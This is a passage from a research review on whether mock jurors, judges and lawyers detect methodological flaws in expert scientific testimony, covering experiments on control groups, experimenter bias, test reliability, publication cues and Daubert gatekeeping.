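An intelligence test raises similar difficulties, since jurors see the score and not the process that produced it. Austin's trial about such a test became the second experiment in Chorn and Kovera's 2019 article. In the version that Palo Alto University describes, 192 mock jurors took part, and the psychologist's testing took one of three forms:

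- she used a highly reliable test and did not know what result to expect;
- she used the same highly reliable test but did have an expectation about the result;
- she did not know what to expect, but the test was less reliable.

The researchers combined each of these with different kinds of cross-examination. Some questioning was naïve, meaning it did not teach jurors about the test's flaws. Other questioning was scientifically informed, and came from either a lawyer or the judge. Earlier in the trial, under questioning by the side that called her, the expert had said only that good psychological tests are both valid and reliable. Under informed questioning, she applied those ideas to her own test, telling the jury whether its reliability was excellent or average and whether experimenter bias might have made it invalid.

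Jurors did not take account of either flaw. The informed questions did not help, no matter who asked them. Chorn and Kovera acknowledge that their cross-examination may have been ineffective, but they could not see what else a lawyer might reasonably have added.

This result is strong for the expert with an expectation, because she openly admitted that her test could be invalid because she had tested only the children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes. In the blind version, she had tested all the pupils without knowing how intelligent anyone expected them to be. The nonblind version therefore had two weaknesses. The psychologist knew what the school suspected, and she had no results from other pupils tested under the same conditions for comparison. Jurors who missed the danger of her expectation could still have noticed that she had tested only one kind of child.

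The reliability result is weaker evidence that jurors miss flaws. Chorn and Kovera call the less reliable test's reliability low, but the expert told the jury it was average, and Austin calls it moderate. A juror who hears that a test has average reliability may reasonably keep trusting it. To know how much to discount the score, she would have to work out a margin of error from a statement about consistency.

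Psychologists calculate a test's standard error by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores, which is 15 points on most intelligence tests, by the square root of one minus the reliability coefficient, a number between 0 and 1. A reliability of 0.95 gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, and a reliability of 0.80 gives one of about 6.7. If a child scores 78, her true score probably lies within about two standard errors of that, which is roughly 71 to 85 on the more reliable test and 65 to 91 on the less reliable one. The wider range includes both children who need a good deal of help and children who are close to average. These reliabilities are examples, not the figures in Austin's trial, but they show how much a juror would have to work out from the word "average".

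Lawyers in Chorn and Kovera's other experiment, however, gave the less reliable test lower ratings of scientific quality. Lay people may need someone to express unreliability in points on the scale before it means much to them, although this experiment did not test that.

The number of jurors also limits what the experiment can show. If each form of testing had 64 jurors, Chorn and Kovera had about an 80% chance, before any correction, of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of them. Jurors are therefore unlikely to have reacted strongly to either flaw. The finding about cross-examination is less secure because it depends on whether the gap between ratings of a good and a poor test was wider after informed questioning than after naïve questioning. Even if half the jurors heard the informed version and it widened that gap by half a standard deviation, the researchers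 had only about a 30% chance of detecting the improvement. They could reliably detect only an improvement of about a whole standard deviation.

### Small samples

Chance has a larger effect on the result of a study with few participants, though such a study is not necessarily biased. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a study of 1,000 people is about ten times as precise as a study of 10. Austin cites several experiments from general psychology in which people without instruction did not recognise that small samples are more likely to give a misleading answer.

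In McAuliff's experiment with 252 jurors, it made no difference to their judgments whether the expert had used a small or a large sample. But in a study by Wiechert and colleagues, both lay participants and participants with doctorates rated the findings of large studies as more reliable than those of small ones.

The findings probably differ because Wiechert and colleagues' participants could compare large studies with small ones, while McAuliff's jurors heard about only one study. Jurors in a real trial usually can't make that comparison either, unless the other side presents a larger study.

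Comparing designs might help jurors catch other flaws too. Nobody in the harassment trial described how the study would have looked with one interviewer instead of two. Lay people who saw both designs together might do better than these experiments suggest. This is worth testing, because a lawyer or an opposing expert could easily describe both designs to a jury.

In Wiechert and colleagues' study, every summary pointed towards the suspect's innocence, but larger samples did not change how guilty participants thought the suspect was. Each of the four groups had only about 90 people, so the study could have missed a small drop in guilt ratings. Still, there is no sign that participants who recognised the stronger evidence gave it much weight.

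### Methods that nobody has tested

The flaws so far concern how someone carried out a study or test. Forensic evidence can have a more basic problem, because nobody may have checked how often the method gives the right answer. The Supreme Court included such checks among the factors for judges to consider, but if a judge admits the evidence without them, jurors have to decide how much their absence matters.

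How often examiners wrongly declare a match can greatly affect how much weight a juror should give their testimony. Suppose an examiner testifies that a shoeprint from a crime scene matches the defendant's shoe. Suppose also that, in tests on prints of known origin, examiners declared a match for 95% of prints made by the shoe in question and 5% of prints made by another shoe. A match is then 19 times as likely if the defendant's shoe made the print. A juror who began with odds of 1 to 10 that it did should now be about 66% sure. If examiners wrongly declared a match for only 1 in 1,000 prints made by another shoe, she should be about 99% sure. If they did so for half of those prints, she should be only about 16% sure. Without such tests, neither she nor the examiner can know which of these figures is closest, however experienced and confident the examiner is.

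Schweitzer and Saks (2009), whose work Austin reviews, found that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence when they met it in a trial than when they read it outside one. Austin suggests that jurors may know that judges screen such evidence, and may therefore take its presence in court as a sign that it is valid. If so, an examiner who never mentions testing might be as persuasive as one who does, since jurors would already assume the evidence was valid.

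Wiechert and colleagues' results also suggest that lay people give little credit for repeated testing. Participants with doctorates rated replications and meta-analyses as more reliable than first studies, while lay participants rated all three about the same. Being told that a study's plan had been registered in advance made no difference to either group. This is harder to call a mistake because, as Wiechert and colleagues point out, a vague plan offers little protection against bias, and registered studies in psychology have not always proved easier to replicate.

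This is only indirect evidence about forensic methods. Wiechert and colleagues varied how thoroughly psychologists had tested a finding about memory, and each version reported at least one study. A juror might overlook the difference between one study and several but still object to a technique with none behind it. A direct test would give two groups of jurors the same match from the same examiner, tell one group that researchers had measured the method's error rate and the other that nobody had, and compare how strong they thought the match was. It would also need a third group who heard nothing about testing, because jurors in real trials will often hear nothing about it. If the third group rated the match as highly as jurors who knew that the method had passed its tests, they would be assuming that it had passed.

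The table lists the results for each flaw. "None" means the researchers found no significant effect, which does not rule out a small one.

| Flaw | Study | Effect on ratings | Effect on verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing control group | McAuliff, 162 jurors | Lower among jurors high in need for cognition | Fewer findings of liability among the same jurors |
| Missing control group | McAuliff and colleagues, 248 jurors | Lower for the evidence and the expert | None |
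| Missing control group | McAuliff and Duckworth, 223 jurors | Lower for the evidence | None |
| Confound or experimenter bias | McAuliff, 252 jurors | None | None |
| Confound or experimenter bias | McAuliff and colleagues, 248 jurors | None | None |
| Confound or experimenter bias | McAuliff and Duckworth, 223 jurors | None | None |
| Poor construct validity | Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert | None | None reported |
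| Nonblind intelligence testing | Chorn and Kovera, 192 jurors | None | None |
| Lower measurement reliability | Chorn and Kovera, 192 jurors | None | None |
| Small sample | McAuliff, 252 jurors | None | None |
| Small sample | Wiechert and colleagues, lay participants | Lower | None on ratings of guilt |
| No replication or meta-analysis | Wiechert and colleagues, lay participants | None | None on ratings of guilt |

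## Why a flaw that is noticed may not be discounted

In McAuliff and Duckworth's trial, nine in ten of the jurors who read that the research assistant knew the predicted result could recall this afterwards. Yet as a group, the jurors who read this version rated the study only about half a point lower than those who read the sound version. Jurors might notice such a detail without marking the study down much for several reasons. They may not know that it weakens the study. They may judge the testimony by something easier to assess, such as the expert's qualifications. Or they may assume that the judge would not have let the expert testify if the research were poor. More than one of these reasons could apply to the same juror, but they call for different remedies.

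### Missing knowledge

McAuliff and Duckworth think jurors probably do not know enough about research methods, and suggest that lay people may need specialised training to recognise a confound or experimenter bias.

*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) provides evidence that people have to learn this kind of reasoning. The study tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on statistical reasoning, "if … then" logic, and methodological reasoning about confounded variables in everyday life. A problem about confounded variables might describe a head teacher who lets teachers volunteer for a new reading scheme. By summer, the volunteers' pupils read better than everyone else's. The scheme may have worked, or the volunteers may have been keener teachers to begin with.

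Methodological reasoning improved among the psychology students but not the law students. Law students get plenty of practice at weighing evidence and arguments, which suggests that this practice does not teach people to look for confounds. Students choose their own subjects, and those who chose psychology may have been readier to learn about research methods. Still, if several years of law school do not improve this reasoning, a few days on a jury probably will not improve it.

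The students also knew there was something to find, because they were answering set problems. Their results show that people can lack this knowledge and can learn it, but not that lacking it is what stops jurors from discounting a flawed study.

Jurors may understand a methodological rule without seeing that it applies to the study in front of them. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) argues that people already have an intuitive version of the law of large numbers, the rule that averages from larger samples tend to be closer to the truth. It reports that brief teaching led people to use the rule more often and better. Something similar may hold for experimenter bias. Most people would be wary of guests' praise for a soup if the cook had beamed at them while serving it, but they may not see that an interviewer in a laboratory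 can influence answers in the same way.

Other results are hard to explain by ignorance alone. The students in Cutler and colleagues' robbery trial knew that suggestive lineup instructions cause mistakes, but they found the witness just as credible when the police had given such instructions. In McAuliff's experiment, jurors low in need for cognition may have known why a control group matters but not used that knowledge. The expert in Chorn and Kovera's study told jurors that her expectations might have made her intelligence test invalid, but they rated the test no lower.

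Even with that last result, lack of knowledge remains a good explanation for why jurors respond so little to confounds and experimenter bias. A juror who hears that a test "might be invalid" still may not understand how a psychologist's expectations could change a child's score, for example by leading her to give one child more time or encouragement than another. The explanation is less convincing for control groups, because many jurors do rate a study lower when it lacks one.

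### Judging the expert instead of the study

McAuliff's distinction between systematic and heuristic processing comes from the heuristic-systematic model of persuasion. For this report's purposes, a closely related theory, the elaboration likelihood model, differs mainly in vocabulary. "Elaboration" means thinking an argument through, and psychologists who use this model call systematic processing "central" and heuristic processing "peripheral." Heuristic processing relies on shortcuts called cues, which include how many arguments the speaker has, how expert or likeable she seems, and whether other people agree with her.

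Motivation is one of the two things that systematic processing requires. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) describes an earlier experiment on it, in which students heard a proposal for compulsory final exams. Some heard that a national commission on higher education had written it, and others that a high-school class had. Students who would not be affected by the exams found the proposal more persuasive when it came from the commission. Students who might have to sit the exams ignored the source and judged the proposal by the quality of its arguments.

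Cooper and colleagues assumed that jurors are motivated, since they want to reach a fair verdict, and looked at ability instead. Their 54 mock jurors watched a one-hour video of a civil trial in which a man blamed his cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals he had worked with. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the defendant company. The biochemist presented the same findings in every version, but in some he said the chemicals had caused "liver disease" in animals, and in others he used the technical terms "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". His credentials also varied. In some versions he had prestigious degrees, had published 45 articles on cancer and edited a journal, and in others his credentials were more modest. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language.

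| Plaintiff's expert | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

The better-qualified expert was more persuasive than the less-qualified one when the testimony used technical language, and slightly less persuasive when it used plain language, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who cannot follow the science rely on the expert's credentials.

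The verdicts support this less well than the article suggests. Judging from the percentages, about 11 of the 12 jurors who heard the impressive expert use technical language found for the plaintiff, as did about 10 of the 16 who heard the modest expert use it. Cooper and colleagues report a probability of .001 from Fisher's exact test, but the same test on those counts gives about .18. A gap at least that large would arise almost one time in five if credentials made no difference. The estimates of probability are better evidence, because the gap between 96% and 49% is large and the pattern across the four versions was highly significant. Even so, Cooper and colleagues assigned jurors to versions in 19 small viewing groups, with as few as four groups per version, so one unusual session could have shifted an average noticeably.

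Another result does not fit the theory well. The impressive expert was much more convincing in technical language than when he made the same arguments in plain language, which jurors should have been able to follow. Cooper and colleagues suggest that impressive-sounding words may have worked as a cue alongside his credentials, or that jurors expected a distinguished scientist to be hard to follow and thought less of him when he wasn't.

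Jurors may also have understood less of the science than their test scores suggest. They answered an average of 7.3 out of 10 true-or-false questions correctly, which the researchers call very good, but someone who guessed every answer would average 5. If jurors guessed whenever they did not know, they knew fewer than half the answers on average.

Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *The “Hired Gun” Effect*, found that mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often, especially when the testimony was complex. Jurors have some reason to care about fees, since an expert who earns a living from testimony has an incentive to please the side that pays, but the fee has no bearing on whether her study had a control group.

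Neither experiment compared a sound study with a flawed one, so they do not show that jurors miss flaws because they rely on cues. The difficulty is also of a different kind. A juror who hears that one woman interviewed the first group of men and another woman the second group understands every word. If she cannot evaluate the study, it is because she does not know why that fact matters, so this explanation partly depends on the previous one. It adds the claim that jurors who lack such knowledge will turn to credentials, publication or some other cue.

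### Publication as a cue

Researchers have tested that claim most directly by studying the effect of publication. A juror who cannot judge a study may infer that it is sound because other scientists reviewed it and a journal published it. This inference is often sensible, though journals do publish flawed research.

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert found in 1999 that jurors rated the study's quality and the expert's trustworthiness higher when the study had been published, but publication did not affect their verdicts or their ratings of her credibility. In their 2008 paper on control groups and need for cognition, McAuliff and Kovera reported no effect of publication on any of these measures.

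In 2010, McAuliff and Duckworth predicted more specifically that jurors would notice the missing control group unaided but would need help with the confound and experimenter bias. They therefore expected publication to raise quality ratings only for the studies with those two flaws. In the published version, the expert said a prestigious journal had accepted his study after favourable reviews by other psychologists. In the unpublished version, he said he had only just finished it.

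Publication had no significant effect on quality ratings, whatever the flaw. This was not because jurors had missed it, since 92% of those who read that the study had appeared in a journal remembered this. It did affect how guilty they thought the defendant was, but only when the study had no control group:

| Version of the study | Guilt rating out of 7, published | Guilt rating out of 7, unpublished |
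|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.00 | 4.85 |
| Missing control group | 6.13 | 4.81 |
| Confound | 4.90 | 5.19 |
| Experimenter bias | 5.04 | 5.50 |

The expert was testifying for the defence, so if publication had made his study more convincing, guilt ratings should have fallen. For the study with no control group, they were 1.32 points higher when it was published. McAuliff and Duckworth point out that people can use cues and think about an argument at the same time, and that jurors could do both only for the one flaw they recognised. That might explain why publication mattered for that study, but not why it hurt the defence.

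Chance is a simpler explanation for the difference in guilt than the possibility that jurors expected more of a published study and held its failings against the defence. The difference is statistically significant, but it appeared on one measure out of several, in a version where nobody had predicted it, and McAuliff and Duckworth doubt that it is robust. If jurors had expected more of the published study, they should also have rated it lower in quality, but their ratings were not significantly lower.

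If publication raised quality ratings by half a standard deviation, it is very unlikely that the 2008 and 2010 experiments would both have failed to detect it. They would both have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about one time in five. Publication may therefore have a small effect, but jurors do not seem to rely on it heavily. Describing the study as unpublished was also a mild test because, as a reviewer of the article noted, jurors may have thought a newly finished study was cutting-edge. A study that several journals had rejected would give them a clearer reason for doubt.

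### Credentials and satisfying explanations

More recent work also casts doubt on how much jurors rely on credentials. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three experiments with 1,853 mock jurors. An expert with either a doctorate or only a bachelor's degree testified about touch DNA, the traces of genetic material people leave on things they handle. The first two experiments also varied whether the expert was the technician who had processed the sample or a supervisor who had not handled it, and the last two varied whether the expert was a man or a woman.

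None of these features consistently affected verdicts. The only consistent predictor was how satisfying jurors found the expert's explanation. Jurors who found it more satisfying thought the expert had more expertise. The testimony supported conviction, and jurors who thought the expert had more expertise were more likely to convict.

The difference from Cooper and colleagues' result may come from sample size, since an experiment with a dozen people per group can easily exaggerate an effect. Cooper and colleagues also varied the expert's universities, publications and editorial work together, which is a bigger change than varying one degree.

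Jurors rate their satisfaction after hearing the expert, and those who already believe him may call his explanation satisfying for that reason. To address this, Gittings and colleagues varied the explanation itself in their third experiment, making the expert more or less confident, clear and fluent. But none of those qualities makes a study's method valid. Gittings and colleagues acknowledge that jurors know whether an explanation satisfies them even when they cannot tell whether it is correct. An expert who explains a confounded study well could therefore satisfy them completely, and they would then be using satisfaction as a cue too.

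The US National Institute of Justice describes an experiment by the psychologist Nicholas Schweitzer that comes closer to comparing a cue with scientific quality. A forensic examiner's experience seemed to influence jurors more than scientific validation of the methods did, but it did not seem to affect their verdicts. Cues at least sometimes change what jurors think of experts, but there is little evidence that jurors rely on them specifically when they miss a flaw.

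### Trust in the court

A juror who wonders about the two interviewers may assume that the judge knew about them and let the study in anyway. She may then conclude that the flaw cannot be serious, even though she noticed it and may have understood it.

Schweitzer and Saks (2009), in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, tested whether admission to a trial makes evidence seem more credible. In two experiments, people were less critical of the same evidence when it was presented inside a trial than outside one. Telling some of the mock jurors that the judge had evaluated the evidence made no difference, and the researchers infer that jurors assume judges check evidence whether or not anyone says so.

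Jurors may not care whether a judge has checked the evidence, and that result may reflect some other difference between trials and other settings. Someone who assesses a study on its own may read it as a critic would, while a juror also has a dispute to settle and other evidence to consider. *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?*, a 2009 blog post about the article, gives some support to the researchers' own reading. It reports that jurors' confidence in the evidence depended heavily on whether they thought a judge had found it acceptable. However, people who like a piece of evidence may also be more willing to believe that a judge approved it. A better test would be to tell jurors that no judge had reviewed the science. If trust in the court makes them lenient, they should then become about as critical as people who see the evidence outside a trial.

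Such trust would be reasonable if judges screened studies well, but the judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment did not. According to the post, many jurisdictions had not adopted *Daubert*, though courts that keep the *Frye* test also do some screening.

Trust in the court cannot be the whole explanation. The judge in McAuliff and Duckworth's trial let the jury hear every version of the study, and jurors still rated the one without a control group clearly lower. If they were only deferring to the judge, they should have excused that flaw too.

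### Information that people know to be false

People may also find it hard to set information aside even when nobody has vouched for it. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, tested this in Belgium with 73 psychology students acting as mock jurors, and then with professional judges. Each student listened to reports of two armed robberies, in which a man and a woman took turns to speak. The researchers told the students that one speaker's statements were all true, and that the other's were all false and came from unrelated cases. Each report had 27 true statements and 7 false ones. The false statements made the crime seem worse in one report, for instance by suggesting that the robber was a regular offender, and less serious in the other, for instance by suggesting that he was sorry.

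Participants then proposed a prison sentence for each robber and rated how dangerous he was. The true parts of the reports were about equally serious, so anyone who ignored the false statements should have treated the two robbers alike. But the false statements affected both the students' and the judges' decisions and their memory of the cases.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) had already found, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, that judges had difficulty ignoring inadmissible evidence. But such evidence may be true, as when a defendant confesses to his own lawyer, and a judge might use it because she wants to reach the right decision. Pantazi and colleagues removed that motive by using statements that participants had no reason to want to rely on. They attribute their result to a truth bias, a tendency to treat information as true by default, which they see as part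 of a wider insensitivity to the source and quality of information.

This makes trust in the court seem less necessary as an explanation, since information can influence people even after someone in authority has told them it is false. It could also explain why jurors might recognise a flaw and still give the study's result too much weight. They may remember the finding that sexualised advertisements changed men's behaviour better than they remember the problem with the interviewers.

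The comparison is loose, though. Participants had to keep track of which of 34 statements in each report were false, and confusion about this could explain part of the effect. A juror has only one or two problems with a study to remember. Pantazi and colleagues also concede that the false statements used the names of the defendant and the victim, which may have made it hard to treat them as unrelated to the case. And a flawed study, unlike a false statement from another case, may still deserve some weight.

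### What would help in each case

If jurors lack knowledge, someone needs to explain how the flaw could have produced the result, because naming it would not be enough. For example, a lawyer who calls the study "confounded" could add that the second interviewer may simply have been chattier, which gives jurors a reason to doubt the finding. A good explanation should make jurors sensitive to flaws, most of all to confounds and experimenter bias.

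If jurors rely on cues because they cannot follow the testimony, plainer language and more time to consider the evidence should help. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, the better-qualified expert lost his advantage when he spoke plainly. But jurors who follow the testimony may still not know what a good study looks like, so they would probably also need an explanation of the flaw. Otherwise they may turn to another cue, such as how fluently the expert speaks. And if satisfying explanations persuade jurors, whoever criticises the study has to explain the flaw at least as well as the expert explained the research.

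If jurors trust the court too much, the judge could tell them that letting a study into evidence does not mean it is sound. On its own, this warning would probably only make jurors more sceptical of all studies, because it gives them no way to tell good ones from bad. It could still be useful alongside an explanation of the flaw, since jurors would no longer see the judge's decision to admit the study as a reason to dismiss the flaw.

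The truth bias is the hardest to correct, because it affected people who knew which information was false. If it also applies to flawed studies, the surest remedy is for the judge to keep them from the jury. The judges in Pantazi and colleagues' experiment were susceptible to the bias too, but a judge who screens a study before a jury trial only has to recognise the flaw. She does not have to disregard the study's findings, because she will not be deciding the verdict.

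## Whether judges and lawyers do better

A judge can keep a flawed study from the jury, and a lawyer can ask for that or question the expert about the flaw. Both see far more expert evidence than jurors do. But neither has to study research methods to qualify, and several years of law school did not improve students' reasoning about confounds. Researchers have surveyed judges about what they know and given judges and lawyers some of the same flawed studies that mock jurors read.

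### What judges know about scientific standards

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges, mostly by telephone. 91% of the judges thought the gatekeeping role was appropriate, but only 52% felt their education had prepared them for it.

The researchers also asked judges what the *Daubert* factors meant. Most judges understood general acceptance (81%) and peer review (71%), but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% error rate. Austin gives 6% for falsifiability, but the researchers themselves reported 5%. Few judges asked the interviewer to explain either idea, which suggests that many did not realise they had misunderstood it.

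General acceptance and peer review both depend on what other scientists think of the work. A judge needs to understand falsifiability and error rate to evaluate the science herself. Judges also gave general acceptance more weight than the other factors, so many may still have been applying something close to the old *Frye* test.

They also disagreed about the purpose of *Daubert*. About 32% thought the Supreme Court had meant to make expert evidence harder to admit, 23% thought the Court had meant to make it easier, and 36% thought the Court had only given judges a set of criteria.

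The survey measured whether judges could explain scientific terms, not whether they could notice flaws in a study. A judge's ability to define falsifiability, for example, doesn't show whether that judge would notice that a study needed a comparison group.

### Judges and the harassment case

Kovera and McAuliff tested this more directly in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*. They gave Florida state judges a summary of the hostile work environment case and the psychologist's proposed testimony about her experiment. Depending on the version, the experiment was sound, lacked a control group, contained a confound, or allowed experimenter bias, and it either had or had not been published in a peer-reviewed journal. The judges said whether they would admit the testimony and why.

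| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it | Judges who named the flaw as a reason to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 17% | – |
| Missing control group | 11% | 8% |
| Confound | 17% | 13% |
| Experimenter bias | 24% | 9% |

Neither the flaws nor publication significantly affected the judges' decisions. At least three in four would have excluded the study, whichever version they read, but they failed to distinguish the sound version from the flawed ones, which they would have excluded about as often. If three in ten of the studies that lawyers offered were flawed, about three in ten of those that such judges admitted would be flawed too.

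The experiment would have had trouble detecting whether judges treated flawed studies differently, because only 17% would admit even the valid one. Admissions could therefore fall by at most 17 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, researchers would need about 100 judges for each version, or 400 in all. The judges may have been slightly harder on the study without a control group, and the experiment could have missed it. It is less likely that many of them recognised experimenter bias, because they admitted the version with that flaw more often than the valid one.

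The judges' reasons are more informative than their rulings, because even a judge who excludes most studies can say what is wrong with a particular one. About nine in ten did not mention the flaw. Some may have noticed it but thought a legal objection was enough, so the percentages in the table are probably a minimum for how many judges noticed it.

Judges with some scientific training rated the valid study more positively than untrained judges did, and the confounded study less positively. This pattern is consistent with sensitivity to confounds, which jurors seldom catch. But the two groups' ratings did not differ for the study without a control group or the one with experimenter bias. The researchers also did not assign the training, so the trained judges may have differed in other ways, such as having been more interested in science to begin with.

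Kovera and McAuliff's results give no sign that judges in general are better than jurors at spotting these flaws, though they do not show that judges are worse. When McAuliff and colleagues gave jurors the same kind of case, the jurors rated the study lower if it had no control group, but their verdicts did not change. The two groups are hard to compare because the judges were deciding a legal question, and a decision to exclude a study may depend on much besides its quality.

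Judges' decisions were also associated with how well they thought jurors could evaluate scientific evidence and how well they thought cross-examination and opposing experts could expose flaws. It makes sense for a judge who trusts jurors and those safeguards to admit more evidence. If that trust is misplaced, however, jurors will hear more weak studies in the courtrooms where judges are relying on them to notice the weaknesses.

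### What judges do in real cases

Judges in an experiment read a short summary alone. In a real case they may also read written arguments and hold a hearing, and their decisions have consequences. Researchers have therefore looked at real cases for signs that *Daubert* made judges examine science more closely.

Austin reviews surveys in which the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked federal trial judges about their most recent civil trial. The share who had admitted the expert testimony fell from 75% in 1991 to 59% in 1998, five years after *Daubert*. But judges who excluded testimony mostly gave traditional legal reasons: it was irrelevant (47%), the expert was unqualified (42%) or it would not help the jury (40%). They cited problems with validity about 18% of the time, and falsifiability or error rates in fewer than 2% of cases.

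Studies of written decisions are less consistent. Dixon and Gill (2002) found that federal judges' standards in civil cases had risen. Groscup and colleagues (2002) read 693 appeal decisions in criminal cases and found that courts admitted expert testimony about as often after *Daubert* as before. The results may differ because one study covered civil cases and the other criminal cases. Admission rates are also a poor measure of strictness, because lawyers who expect a tougher judge may stop offering their weakest experts, which could keep the rate the same even if standards had risen.

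In *Judicial gatekeeping and the social construction of the admissibility of expert testimony*, Merlino, Murray and Richardson (2008) analysed 192 federal cases and found that, as time passed after *Daubert*, judges wrote about more characteristics of the expert but no more characteristics of the evidence. Jurors who cannot follow the science may turn to the expert's credentials, and judges may do something similar when they feel unsure about a scientific assessment they have to write. Judges have more reason to do so, though, because the rules require them to check whether the expert is qualified.

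Some judges may see a problem and admit the evidence anyway. In interviews for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, judges said experts should not give opinions in court without disclosing the basis for them. But they also said many judges tend to admit such testimony, because of outside pressure and because courts have admitted it before. Teaching these judges more about research methods would not remove the pressure or change the past rulings.

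Judges also depend on lawyers to raise objections. Mathers (2023) cites research showing that courts routinely admit psychological tests with weak measurement properties and that lawyers rarely challenge them. When a lawyer does object, the judge often admits the test anyway.

### Lawyers who object to nearly everything

Kovera, Russano and McAuliff (2002) gave lawyers the same materials that the Florida judges had received. The lawyers specialised in employment law, so the harassment case was in their own field. When the researchers asked them to imagine that the other side was calling the psychologist, 95% said they would file a motion to exclude her testimony, whatever the quality of the study. Most explained that they would routinely try to exclude expert evidence that hurt their case.

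Objecting to a study regardless of its quality makes sense for a lawyer, whose job is to win for the client, but the judge learns nothing about the study from such an objection. The lawyer's reasons for objecting could still help her, but only 5% of the lawyers who objected cited the study's validity, and only about half of those, or roughly one in forty of all who objected, identified the right flaw.

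The questions the lawyers planned for cross-examination were not much better. According to Kovera, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, they rarely mentioned internal validity, and they challenged it as often for the sound study as for the flawed ones. Such a challenge would therefore give a judge or juror no reason to think the study was any worse.

The lawyers rated the study as better science when the field generally accepted it, but a flaw in the study did not affect their ratings. General acceptance is one of the *Daubert* factors, so they had a legal reason to consider it, but the result also suggests that they were relying on other people's opinion of the study.

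It is unclear whether this last result comes from the same lawyers. In an experiment with attorneys that Kovera and McAuliff reported in 2009, the study either had or lacked a control group and either was or was not generally accepted, a simpler design than the one with three flaws. But Austin's dissertation and Palo Alto University's extracts from Chorn and Kovera's article both present the effect of general acceptance and the 95% figure as results of one study. The 2009 report and the report of the three-flaw design may share data, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence.

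### Judges and lawyers on an intelligence test

Austin asked 95 lawyers to take the plaintiff's side in a case based on a real one, *Hoffman v. Board of Education of the City of New York* (1978). A young boy had scored 74 on an intelligence test given by a school psychologist. The cutoff for remedial classes was 75, so the school placed him in remedial classes, and he stayed in them until he was 17. A later test showed that his intelligence was average. He sued, and the school planned to call the psychologist as its expert.

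As in the jurors' trial, her testing took one of three forms: a highly reliable test given blind (without knowing what score to expect), the same test given nonblind, or a less reliable test given blind. Reliability coefficients were between 0.89 and 0.96 for the highly reliable test and between 0.64 and 0.73 for the less reliable one.

| Version of the testing | Average quality rating out of 7 | Would move to exclude | Asked about tester's bias, unprompted |
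|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability, blind | 4.05 | 48% | 2 of 29 |
| High reliability, nonblind | 4.12 | 45% | 10 of 29 |
| Lower reliability, blind | 3.57 | 70% | 2 of 32 |

Chorn and Kovera's later article describes 95 lawyers and the same three versions, almost certainly Austin's sample, so these lawyers should count only once.

They rated the less reliable test about half a standard deviation lower than the others, a statistically significant difference. They may also have been more likely to move to exclude it. The difference in motions was not significant across the three versions, but it was when Austin combined the two high-reliability versions and compared them with the third. She made that comparison after seeing the first result, so it is only suggestive. The published article reports no effect on motions.

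Lawyers were less likely to seek exclusion here than in the harassment case, where 95% would have done so. Several who would not seek it here said they would rather attack the expert in cross-examination. The sample may also have contributed to this difference. Austin found her lawyers through acquaintances, who passed the invitation on to others. The lawyers had practised for six and a half years on average, and many did not specialise in cases like this one.

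#### The right rating for the wrong reason

The lawyers rated the less reliable test lower, but their questions would not have shown a jury what was wrong with it. Austin asked them for five questions to put to the psychologist. None of the 32 who read about the less reliable test asked whether a child would get a similar score on a second attempt, or whether another examiner would have given the same score. Six asked something about the test's reliability, but so did seven of those who read about the reliable, blind test. When Austin then asked specifically for questions about reliability and validity, the lawyers who read about the less reliable test still asked no more questions about reliability than the others did.

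Some lawyers also misread the coefficients. One who had read that they fell between 0.64 and 0.73 wrote, "This test had nearly a 30 percent error rate, correct?" A reliability coefficient of 0.73 means that about 73% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between children and the rest comes from inconsistency in the measurement. It does not mean that 27% of scores are wrong. A psychologist could easily correct the lawyer in front of the jury, which might make the test seem better than it was.

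The boy's lawyer could have asked a better question, which was how the psychologist knew that the boy's true score was below the cutoff. He had scored 74, one point below it. On the usual scale for intelligence tests, a reliability coefficient of 0.64 gives a standard error of 9 points, and one of 0.73 gives about 8, so his true score could plausibly have been anywhere from the high 50s to about 90. Even a coefficient of 0.96 leaves a range of 68 to 80, so the lawyer could have asked this about either test.

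Chorn and Kovera's jurors did not rate the less reliable test lower, but this does not show that lawyers understand reliability better. The lawyers read the test's reliability as a number, while the jurors heard an expert call it "excellent" or "average". Someone who knew nothing about reliability could guess that 0.68 is a poor score and 0.92 a good one.

#### More lawyers caught the tester's expectations than the ratings suggest

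Some lawyers seem to have noticed experimenter bias, even though lawyers rated the nonblind test slightly higher than the blind one. A third of those who read about the nonblind test asked the psychologist about her expectations without any prompting, about five times the proportion in the other two groups. Seven lawyers, all of whom had read the nonblind version, also mentioned her possible bias when explaining whether they would seek exclusion.

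The ratings were a poor measure of this because many lawyers had misread the sound version. Of those who read that the psychologist did not know what score to expect, only 57% said so when asked afterwards. Of those who read the nonblind version, in which she did know, 14% wrongly gave the same answer. The two groups' beliefs about her therefore differed much less than the testimony did. If believing that she knew lowered a lawyer's rating by half a standard deviation, the groups' average ratings would differ by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. With about 30 lawyers in each group, Austin had roughly one chance in eight of detecting a difference that small.

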